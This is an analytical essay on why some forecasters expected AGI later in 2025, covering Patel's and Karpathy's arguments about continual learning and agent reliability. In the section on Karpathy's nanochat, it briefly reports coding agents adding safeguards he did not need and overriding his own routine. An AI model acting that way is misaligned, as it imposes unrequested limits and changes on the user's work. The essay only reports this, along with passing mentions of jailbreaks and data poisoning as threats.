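# Continual learning and agent reliability as reasons for later AGI timelines in 2025

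## What an AGI timeline is and what agents could do in early 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a human expert can do at a computer. In early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted it would arrive within about five years. Over the following months, several well-known researchers and commentators argued for later dates or moved their own dates later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known arguments for later dates. They focused more on ordinary work than on raw intelligence, arguing that models at the time did not improve by doing a job, needed far more practice than a person, and tended to go wrong on long tasks.

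### Dates as probabilities

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone, including the chance that it never will. Newspapers tend to print a single year, which may be the median (the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone) or the mode (the single most likely year).

An invented forecaster at the start of 2025 might spread the points like this:

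| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 15% | 27% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 77% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The mode is 2027, the only year with a probability as high as 15%. The median falls near the end of 2029, when the cumulative probability crosses 50%. The median is later than the mode because only a couple of years come before the peak, while many decades come after it. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving a 73% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year.

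Real forecasts often have this shape. In a June essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described AGI timelines as "very lognormal", meaning that the probability of AGI arriving in a given year rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly. Companies had been increasing the computing power of their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, and Patel thought that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond about 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, he argued, the chance of it arriving in each later year drops.

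Mixing up the mode and the median has caused confusion. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario published that April, depicts AI overtaking people during 2027, which was its authors' mode; their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's own public wording was not always clear either. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, predicting agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", with no mention of modes.

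A forecaster's median can also move later just because time passes. Suppose 2025 and 2026 go by without AGI and the invented forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster then spreads the 12 percentage points of probability from those years proportionally over the other 88, which moves the median from late 2029 to the summer of 2030. The mode stays at 2027. So a median that moves later by a few months a year doesn't necessarily reflect any discovery about what models cannot do.

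A timeline also depends on which milestone it predicts. In his essay, Patel gave even odds by 2028 for an AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and by 2032 for one that learned on the job as well as a person.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard account of the stages of training.

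In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, and the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out to Patel in a May 2025 interview that this training signal is rich, because the model gets a correction at every token, even when it gave the right one only a 1% chance.

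The developer then refines the model, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a program that must pass tests. It gives much sparser feedback than pretraining, since a model may take hundreds of steps and get back one bit of information, success or failure. Sholto Douglas, who worked on RL at Anthropic and joined Bricken in the interview, added that the model has to succeed some of the time or it has no reward to learn from. Longer tasks make RL harder because training must wait for the whole attempt to finish before it can be scored.

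After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Anything it learns from a user is held in the context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Patel described writing an essay with a model passage by passage. Its early suggestions were bad, but after Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about Patel's taste. Some products reduce this loss by saving notes or a summary and adding them to the next session's context. Developers also update their models between releases, but on their own schedule and with their own data, so these updates fall far short of letting an assistant remember from one day to the next what its user explained.

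An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a typical loop. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context. The model reasons in text about what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs input from the user.

### Three things that seemed to be missing

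Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, like the improvement an employer expects from a new hire over the first six months. A model with fixed weights does not improve this way. Its work can improve for the rest of a session after a user corrects it, but the user has to repeat the correction in the next session unless it was saved in a note. In the May interview, Douglas treated it as an open question whether written notes would be enough or whether the weights would have to change for each user.

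Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn as fast as people. Developers can make up for slow learning with more data and computing power where both are plentiful, as they are for text and code, but recordings of people doing their taxes are harder to get.

Reliability over long tasks is the ability to keep a job on course through many steps, including noticing and fixing mistakes. Agents in 2025 could sometimes finish long jobs but were not dependable at much shorter ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed half the time.

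A system could have any one of these abilities without the other two. Agent-2, a fictional model in the *AI 2027* scenario, keeps learning indefinitely because its makers update its weights every day. The updates use enormous quantities of fresh data, so Agent-2 need not learn efficiently, and they don't guarantee that it can finish a week-long project. Patel's writing assistant learned efficiently, improving after a single example, but retained none of the improvement. A hypothetical tax agent that practised on ten million returns before its weights were frozen might file every return correctly without learning anything more about its client over five years.

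People close to the subject disagreed about which gap mattered most. Bricken still blamed a shortage of "nines of reliability", as in 99% or 99.9% success. Douglas had held that view a year earlier, but now thought that agents mainly lacked context and struggled with sprawling, loosely defined work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's essay, thought that programming agents' failures had little to do with learning on the job. In his view, they could not yet match a human given three hours, and usually failed because they were confused or poor at acting as agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubted that continual learning was a distinct thing and suspected that the real difference was sample efficiency. The disagreement matters for timelines because, if Greenblatt was right, an agent could become a very good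 programmer with no advance in continual learning.

### What people expected of 2025

In the February talk *Why Agent Engineering*, Shawn Wang (2025), who runs a conference series for AI engineers, named Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Greg Brockman and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the advocates of the phrase "year of agents". He admitted he had been a sceptic, and told the audience that calling 2025 the year of agents did not make it so. In a game at the same event the day before, "agents" had come second among the buzzwords people were tired of hearing.

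Advocates' promises varied considerably. Despite its headline, Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reported modest expectations. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing chores such as filling out forms and making restaurant reservations. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) went much further, writing that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Altman also thought AGI would probably come "during this president's term", which would mean by January 2029.

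OpenAI released its first general agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025, only to subscribers in the United States on its most expensive individual plan. The company's own test results give a fair picture of the state of the art. On OSWorld, a set of tasks that involve controlling a whole computer, the model behind Operator succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the previous best model and 72.4% for people. OpenAI also published results for a handful of tasks that it had run ten times each. The agent put a shopping list into a to-do application all ten times, but it found a suitable house on a property site three times and formatted a short text in an unfamiliar editor four times.

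One pair of those trials is more informative than the averages. OpenAI asked the agent to find a London concert hall for 150 people, with parking and wheelchair access, at under £90 an hour. The agent succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the request gave exact hours and suggested looking in the website's filters section, but in only three of ten without those hints. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that the agent often needed guidance most employers wouldn't expect to give an assistant.

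Whether the slogan came true depends on the definition of an agent. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison accepted it for models that run tools in a loop, since coding agents of that kind were already good. Karpathy meant something one would hire in place of an employee or intern, and said that would take about a decade. Willison (2025) noted this difference in definitions in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Altman's version fared badly. Operator became part of ChatGPT Agent in July, which peaked at four million weekly users among paying subscribers. Within a few months it had fewer than one million, according to The Information, in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, and OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents. The decline is evidence about demand as much as about ability, since the article's source said that people did not quite know what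 to do with a general-purpose agent in a browser.

*AI 2027* predicted much more than the slogan did, though not for 2025 itself. Its entry for the middle of that year is titled "Stumbling Agents" and describes products that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Rapid progress comes later, when a fictional company uses its models to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 those models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. Clumsy agents in the summer of 2025 were therefore consistent with the scenario.

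Staff at the laboratories made shorter-term forecasts that were easier to check. In the May interview, Douglas expected that within a year software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, and that by May 2026 a model could apply three effects in Photoshop when told to. Patel pressed for a date when a model could do taxes, including searching through receipts and emails. Douglas did not expect a model to do them in May 2026 "with a high degree of trust". For the end of 2026, the answer was a firm yes on expense reports and, on the full tax return, yes if someone at a laboratory cared enough to train for it. In an essay a few weeks later, Patel summarized this as a forecast of reliable computer use by the end of 2026 and bet against it. His summary was a little stronger than what Douglas and Bricken had said, but he did disagree with them.

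Kokotajlo, Douglas and Patel could all have watched Operator search for a concert hall and agreed on its faults. They disagreed about how long such faults would last and whether AI had to overcome them before it could start to speed up its own development. Given what models had learned to do by December 2026, were the missing abilities a good reason in 2025 to expect AGI later? And had the people who thought so found new evidence, or restated what they already believed?

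## Dwarkesh Patel: models that do not learn on the job cannot replace employees

By the summer of 2025 Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do some of the work of producing his podcast, and he still paid people to do it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the essay he published on 2 June, he wrote that the experience had "extended my timelines" and tried to work out why the tools had disappointed him. His argument goes like this:

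1. Models are mediocre even at short, self-contained tasks with text, which ought to suit them best.
2. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
3. A user has no way to make a model improve like that. It keeps nothing from one session to the next except written notes, and notes are a poor substitute for practice.
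4. So a model may do many of the tasks that make up a job, but it cannot hold the job.

### Five out of ten

The tasks were rewriting automatic transcripts for readability, picking out clips to post online, and drafting essays passage by passage. Patel rated the models 5/10. That is one user's opinion of work that depends heavily on his own taste, but it carries some weight because the tasks are short and don't involve unfamiliar software, so the usual explanations for an agent's failure don't apply. He thought the newest models really were reasoning, and he granted that Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could "technically" rewrite a transcript. He still hired a person to do it, because a person would learn what he liked.

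Patel supported the second premise with the example of his own editors. They had become very good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience responded to, and nobody had needed to design a training course for each part of their work.

Patel illustrated the third point with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, each student instead gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No student will learn to play this way, however often the teacher revises the notes. Patel thought that users who kept rewriting a model's instructions were in the teacher's position, with a new student at every session.

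Patel considered some ways round this. A capable enough model might turn a user's remark into practice problems and train itself on them with RL. Patel thought this would be very hard to build and doubted that it would work across different kinds of task, though Greenblatt replied that RL could come much closer to human learning than Patel suggested. A simpler fix is to compress each session into a summary, as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code did. Patel had seen Claude Code undo an optimisation that had taken the two of them some effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of what a worker knows is written down.

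Another idea is to make the context window so long that the session never has to end. Patel discussed it in July in a podcast interview, Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, and objected to the amount of computation it would take. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which relates each token to all the tokens before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs roughly *n*²/2 comparisons. Doubling the text quadruples the work, and going from a million tokens, about what the best models could then handle, to a billion would multiply it by a million. Developers had found ways to reduce the computation by a constant factor, but Patel knew of none that stopped it from growing with the square of the text's length.

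### If progress stopped

Bricken had told Patel in May that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar work would be automated within five years, because it was valuable enough and data on the tasks was easy enough to collect. Patel disagreed, writing that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He argued that more data would let models do more subtasks passably, but they still couldn't build up the context an employee has.

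He gave no calculation for the 25%, and it can't be derived from his premises. They do give reason to expect a gap between the share of tasks a model can perform and the share of jobs it can take over. The size of that gap depends on how far employers can reorganise work around a model that doesn't learn on the job.

Mowshowitz thought users could do a great deal to make up for a model's inability to learn on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggested that Patel could start each session by giving the model a collection of past exercises, and could protect an optimisation with a comment in the code, as a human programmer would. He also thought the saxophone analogy was unfair, because a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes and whatever tools the job needs. A hundred hours spent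 preparing a model is very little compared with the time and money it takes to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that often lasts another four, and in many ordinary jobs a new employee costs more than they bring in for years.

This objection most weakens the 25% figure. While models improve every few months, a company has little reason to spend years fitting one into a job, since the next model may make the effort worthless. If progress stopped, companies would no longer have that reason to wait. Patel has to assume that most of them would then try and fail, or find it too expensive, and he made a better case for this assumption in December.

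### Why using a computer looked hard

Patel also bet against agents reliably operating a computer through its screen by the end of 2026. His argument for this doesn't depend on continual learning.

Part of the problem was that an agent doing someone's taxes might run for two hours before its work could be scored. A laboratory can run thousands of attempts at once, but if it waits for the scores before adjusting the model, it can adjust it at most twelve times a day. Each attempt also needs more computing power than a text problem because the model has to process images of the screen.

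Data was scarce too, since no set of recordings of people using computers matched the scale of the internet's text. Patel borrowed a comparison from the company Mechanize, which had asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Unlimited computing power would not have made up for the missing text. He said he might be wrong, since a model may learn a lot about how software is laid out from text alone, and a model that writes good interfaces could generate millions of toy interfaces to practise on. But he had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data.

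His last reason came from the history of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The method behind such models looks simple. As the Chinese company DeepSeek later described it for its own R1, it is RL on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. Yet Patel counted two years from the launch of GPT-4 to the release of o1, though it was nearer eighteen months, from March 2023 to the first preview in September 2024. He reasoned that if such a simple idea took that long to get working, computer use would take longer, since it was messier and had less data.

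Mowshowitz replied that the two years included the time spent having the idea and committing to it. He estimated that going from knowing the idea worked to fully implementing it took about four months. He also pointed out that most computer tasks break down into short steps, such as clicking the right button, that are easy to check individually. That seems the more serious objection, because checking each step removes much of the two-hour wait. Some of the wait remains, because an agent can click every button correctly and still fail to notice that an invoice is missing.

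### Even odds on 2028 and 2032

Patel gave dates for two milestones at which he would take a bet at even odds:

- **2028:** an AI can do his small business's taxes from end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes chasing receipts on different websites, emailing people for invoices, filling out the form and sending it to the tax authority.
- **2032:** an AI can learn any white-collar job by doing it, "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

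He didn't say whether he meant the beginning or the end of those years. Mowshowitz, who was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both, assumed the end.

Both dates rest on rough analogies with OpenAI's GPT models. Patel thought computer use in 2025 was at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, and that doing a business's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. Four years from mid-2025 is 2029, slightly later than he bet. He saw no obvious way to add on-the-job learning to existing models, but he thought seven years was a long time in AI because GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

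These dates are early for such a famous sceptical essay. Patel told Bankless that people had perhaps read too much into its title. He was arguing with people who expected AGI in about two years, and he thought markets and the wider public expected far too little of AI. Kokotajlo, whose own forecast was closer to two years, replied that their only serious disagreement was about on-the-job learning.

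Patel's view of the odds was "this decade or bust," which makes 2032 look less like a prediction of that particular year. He expected that once companies could no longer keep multiplying their computing power, progress would depend mainly on better algorithms, and the easiest improvements would run out. If AI missed his dates, the world might stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. In the July interview, he said that if scaling was going to produce AGI, it had to do so by 2028.

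If the chance per year drops sharply after 2030, an even chance by 2032 puts much of the probability before 2030. That is in some tension with Patel's view that it was hard to see how models could learn to learn on the job in those years. He also told Bankless that continual learning would need some algorithmic progress, because longer contexts and more RL would not be enough. If progress depends on a new idea, slower growth in computing power should matter less. More computing power does make ideas easier to test, which may be what Patel had in mind, but he didn't make that argument.

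### What Patel had said earlier

Patel did not say in June what his timelines had been before he built the podcast tools. His earliest dated estimate cited here is from *Will scaling work?*, an essay published on 26 December 2023. Most of it is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Patel himself then gave a 70% chance that bigger models, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and language models were a dead end.

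The Skeptic's lines already contain some of the 2025 argument. The Skeptic complains that models reason badly after training on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, and that common benchmarks don't measure whether a model can do a job over a month. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can make changes to real software, GPT-4 had scored 1.7% and Claude 2 had scored 4.8%. But the debate was mainly about whether developers would run out of training data, and the Skeptic estimated the shortfall at a factor of 100,000.

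The next estimate, 60% by 2040, is older than the June essay. It is easy to misdate because the hosts of the July 2025 interview quoted it from *The Scaling Era*, Patel's book of interviews. Patel didn't dispute it, and explained it by the abilities that models still lacked and by an intuition that things often take longer than people think. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode recorded with Bricken and Douglas, Patel announced the book's release on 25 March 2025, and Arena's review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, gives the book's cutoff for new material as November 2024.

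Patel also said in the March episode that a conversation with people at the research group Epoch AI had changed his mind within the past week on "some pretty fundamental things" about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI abilities. He gave no date for AGI and didn't say which way his views had moved, but he said that models lacked the long-term coherence needed to build a successful company. Three days later, according to the written summary in TBPN's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), he argued that models were cheap enough but not useful enough, since agents were still unreliable and call centres were still fully staffed. He gave a 10–20% chance that AI would stagnate for fifty years or more, mostly because deep learning might be the wrong approach.

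Patel had developed most of his June argument by May. In his interview with Douglas and Bricken, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he objected that models reset at the end of each session, and asked whether labs faced "a decade of grinding" through separate training environments for every skill. Douglas expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two, and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel answered that nobody had vetoed the use of AI at his podcast, and that the models just lacked some abilities that people had.

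| Date | Milestone | Patel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI | 70% by 2040 |
| Book published March 2025 | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | A small business's taxes, end to end | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | 50% by 2032 |
| July 2025 | AGI | Slightly later than 2032 |
| December 2025 | AGI | In "the next decade or two" |

Patel's definition of AGI has varied. In 2023 he had in mind AI that could automate most cognitive labour. In July 2025 he suggested AI that could do perhaps 90% of what people can do at a desk, and in December AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

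The only visible lengthening of Patel's timelines before the June essay is the drop from 70% to 60%. The 60% fits well with what he said in July. If he gave AGI an even chance by, say, 2033, then 60% by 2040 adds only ten percentage points over the following seven years, the kind of slow increase he expected once scaling had ended. His hundred hours may well have lengthened timelines that he had never published. But none of these earlier statements gives a shorter timeline than the June dates, and in a thread announcing the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Patel called his timelines only "slightly longer" than those of many of his guests.

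### Training in skills one by one

Six months later Patel found a new argument in how AI companies were spending their money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December, he described a supply chain of companies that built RL environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this posed a dilemma for anyone who expected AGI soon. If models will shortly be able to learn on the job, training in these skills beforehand is wasted effort. If they won't, he argued, AGI is not close, since people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use.

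AI companies were spending billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this practice to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Millidge took the spending as a sign that models lacked "the critical core of learning", and moved slightly towards longer timelines. Patel saw the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate existing robot hardware by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But developers had to gather data from a thousand different homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

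One reply is that training in common skills once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn them for every customer. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought it missed how much of a job is particular to one workplace. He described a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this was a mistake, because a laboratory that prepares its slides in its own way would need its own training run, and then another for its next small task. He argued that every job includes a hundred judgements like this a day, and that people are valuable because employers don't have to build a training pipeline for each judgement.

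The story supports the 25% estimate better than anything in the June essay, because it explains why employers might give up on fitting fixed models into jobs even with years to try. It supports the estimate less well if a model can learn a lab's conventions from a page of instructions and a few labelled slides.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company might pay to train its models in Excel because customers want that skill this year, even if it expected models to learn such skills unaided in three years. Its spending would then show only that it didn't expect continual learning before the investment paid off. Practising enough different skills might also make a model quicker at learning new ones, in which case the training would be a step towards continual learning.

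Some people with short timelines replied that the clumsy training only had to produce an automated AI researcher, because millions of copies of it could then work out how to learn efficiently. To Patel this sounded like the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also argued that a model doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides to automate AI research, so the companies' spending on such skills suggested that they didn't believe this would happen either. But a company might also spend this way if it wanted to sell consulting software while it automated research.

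Patel also rejected the idea that AI was already capable enough and businesses were just slow to adopt it. He argued that companies hire people all the time despite the risk of choosing badly, and that a real AGI would be easier to take on because it could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below what AGI would bring in, and took the gap as a measure of how much the models couldn't do. By 2030, he expected AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and significant progress on continual learning, but not the automation of all knowledge work.

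### How fast the gains would come

Although the lack of continual learning was Patel's main reason for expecting AGI later, he thought that solving it would change the world very quickly. When an accountant learns something on the job, other accountants benefit only if someone teaches them. Copies of a model could work as accountants, lawyers and programmers at the same time, and their developer could merge what they learned into a single model. That model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. In June Patel thought it might soon become a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, even if nobody discovered another algorithm. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", to distinguish it from one in which AI improves itself by writing better AI software.

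In June, Patel had said he expected a broken early version of continual learning long before one that worked as well as a person, since companies had every incentive to release whatever they had. In December he said that a laboratory that suddenly found a complete solution might well leave the others behind, but he expected gradual progress like that of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context window. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel predicted that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That range covers roughly the first half of the 2030s and includes his June date of 2032.

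Such a slow start would give competitors time to catch up. They could try the new feature, work out roughly how it had been done, then copy it and improve on it. Patel also expected diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand copies of a model to work as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. Earlier advantages that were supposed to be self-reinforcing, such as data from large numbers of chatbot users, had done little to stop the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so.

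The argument that competitors would copy a breakthrough is strongest for the method itself. They would find it much harder to reproduce what a company's models had learned from millions of hours inside other firms, because they couldn't discover it by trying out the product. To rule out a runaway lead, Patel therefore needs the returns from experience to diminish quickly, but he said only that this wouldn't surprise him.

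## Andrej Karpathy: useful agents will take a decade

When Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, both thought that models' failure to learn on the job held them back. Karpathy saw this as one of several problems, and he expected solving them all to take about ten years. Patel titled the episode "AGI is still a decade away". According to Fortune (2025), the head of a prediction-market company wrote on X that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

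### What the ten years are for

Karpathy used the phrase "the decade of agents" in response to the slogan that 2025 would be the year of agents. In the interview, he asked Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and to consider when he would prefer to give work to Claude or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, over his own staff. Karpathy said Patel wouldn't do so yet because the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't work well enough with images and other media, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them.

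Despite his ten-year timeline, Karpathy already used Claude and Codex every day and called them "extremely impressive". He expected AI to take over work gradually, starting with jobs like those in call centres, where the tasks are repetitive and entirely digital. Even there, he thought AI might handle 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise the AIs. He suspected that some companies would replace staff with AI and rehire some of them a year or two later.

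It is less clear what would arrive after ten years. Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, which he said was OpenAI's definition when it started. That definition includes physical work, although he was willing to set that aside. An intern meets a much lower standard, since companies hire interns who can do only a few things and need supervision. Mowshowitz thought a decade was "an eternity" for useful agents but less unreasonable for full AGI, and wondered whether Karpathy's standard for an agent amounted to AGI. If it did, Karpathy's forecast is compatible with agents doing a great deal of paid work well before 2035.

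Karpathy clarified his position in a post on X after the interview. He wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" and seemed slow only compared with the hype. He also listed the work that remained before anyone would prefer an AI to a person for an arbitrary job, much of it unrelated to a model's intelligence: routine engineering, integration with other systems, sensors and actuators for the physical world, societal adjustment, protection against attacks such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, and more research.

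In the same post, he called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with those of a growing number of AI sceptics. His ten-year timeline would imply that the partygoers expected AGI in one or two years. Mowshowitz, who quoted the passage, found that extreme. He estimated that the people he followed expected AGI in 4 to 10 years, which would put Karpathy at the slow end of a fairly ordinary range.

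### Fifteen years of watching predictions

Patel said he could list what models lacked but had no idea how to estimate when they would gain it, and asked why it would take ten years instead of one or fifty. Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years in AI and had seen how people's predictions turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

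Some of that experience was his own. In 2016 he worked at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse for tasks on simple web pages, such as booking flights. The agent clicked more or less at random and learned by RL from the results, but it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Karpathy came to believe that researchers had repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early. He thought they first needed language models, which give an agent a general understanding of text and the world before it starts practising. By 2025 agents were built on language models, but he thought they might still be missing other parts.

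He also expected the next ten years to look something like the previous ten. He had once rebuilt a neural network that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun made in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and tried to improve it with modern methods. Algorithmic improvements from the next 33 years halved its error rate, but reducing it further took more computation and ten times as much training data. Karpathy concluded that AI advances through many modest gains in data, hardware, software and algorithms, none of which dominates.

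Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect 2025–2035 to resemble 2015–2025, because companies were investing far more than before and AI was already speeding up AI research. He also doubted that everything had to improve together, since developers can often make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another. Karpathy remembered reputable people predicting too much too soon, but Mowshowitz pointed out that progress since 2018 had far exceeded what most people expected. Someone who has spent 15 years among enthusiasts may have seen more optimistic predictions fail than pessimistic ones.

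Karpathy's estimate is an experienced researcher's hunch, and he presented it as one. He didn't give probabilities for earlier or later dates, so it isn't clear whether ten years is his median or how much any particular result should change his estimate.

Karpathy's one fresh piece of evidence came from nanochat, which he had just spent a little over a month writing. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. They kept trying to replace the routine he had written for keeping eight processors in step during training with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated functions. He found agents good at boilerplate and helpful in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well, but he preferred autocomplete for most of nanochat.

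Patel pointed out that forecasts of very rapid progress usually rely on AI automating AI research, and nanochat was close to that kind of work. Karpathy agreed that this was part of why his timelines were longer. He said models were poor at writing code that nobody had written before, which AI researchers need. Nanochat was one unusual program by an expert with exacting standards, so it is weak evidence of what agents could do for an average programmer, but it is more relevant to whether they could speed up AI research in the autumn of 2025.

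### The march of nines

Karpathy said he got many of his intuitions from self-driving cars. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk he gave to students at the startup investor Y Combinator in June 2025, he described a 2013 ride with a friend who worked on what became Waymo. The car drove them around Palo Alto for about half an hour, on highways and ordinary streets, without anyone intervening. He thought self-driving was imminent, but engineers were still working on it twelve years later.

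He gave a much smaller example of the same gap between a demonstration and a product. He had used an AI model to write the code for an app that generates pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. The app was running on his laptop within a few hours. Making it a real service, with logins, payments and a web address, took another week, mostly spent clicking through settings in a browser.

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, and he described it to Patel as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his experience each additional nine takes about the same amount of work.

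This explains why a product can seem nearly finished for years. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every hundred attempts. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same amount of work but prevents less than one failure per hundred. Users notice the first improvement much more than the second, but a company that wants to remove the human supervisor may need both, and several more.

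Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three during his five years there, which works out to one nine every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a system that started at 90% would take roughly seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. Karpathy didn't make this calculation, and the result may be close to his ten-year estimate only by coincidence, because nobody knows how many nines an office job requires.

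The rule is also about the amount of work each nine takes, not the time. Suppose four more nines would take eight years at a constant level of effort. If effort doubled every year, the first three years would complete seven of those eight years' work, and the rest would be finished soon afterwards. A march of nines is therefore compatible with much shorter timelines if Mowshowitz is right that AI development is accelerating. Karpathy's estimate of a decade depends on both the rule and his assumption that progress will continue at something like its past pace.

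### Is office work like driving?

Safety is the obvious difference between self-driving cars and coding agents. Patel told Karpathy that people often blame the slow arrival of self-driving cars on how much harm a failure can do. He said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release.

Karpathy accepted that many tasks don't carry this kind of risk, but thought serious software did. A bug can create a security hole that leaks the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he saw almost no limit to how bad a software failure could get. Patel added that an agent writes code so quickly that it would do seven years' worth of work in far less time. Karpathy thought software was in some ways harder than driving, because it covers so many kinds of problems.

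His reply is convincing for the code that runs a bank or a hospital, but less so for most office work. A colleague can read a draft contract before it goes out, and an accountant can correct an invoice the following week, but nobody can undo a collision. Programmers can also test code before they release it. Karpathy's own standard, an intern, weakens the comparison with driving, since no employer expects an intern to get things right 99.999% of the time. Employers do expect an intern to notice mistakes and not repeat them every day, which depends more on learning than on extreme reliability.

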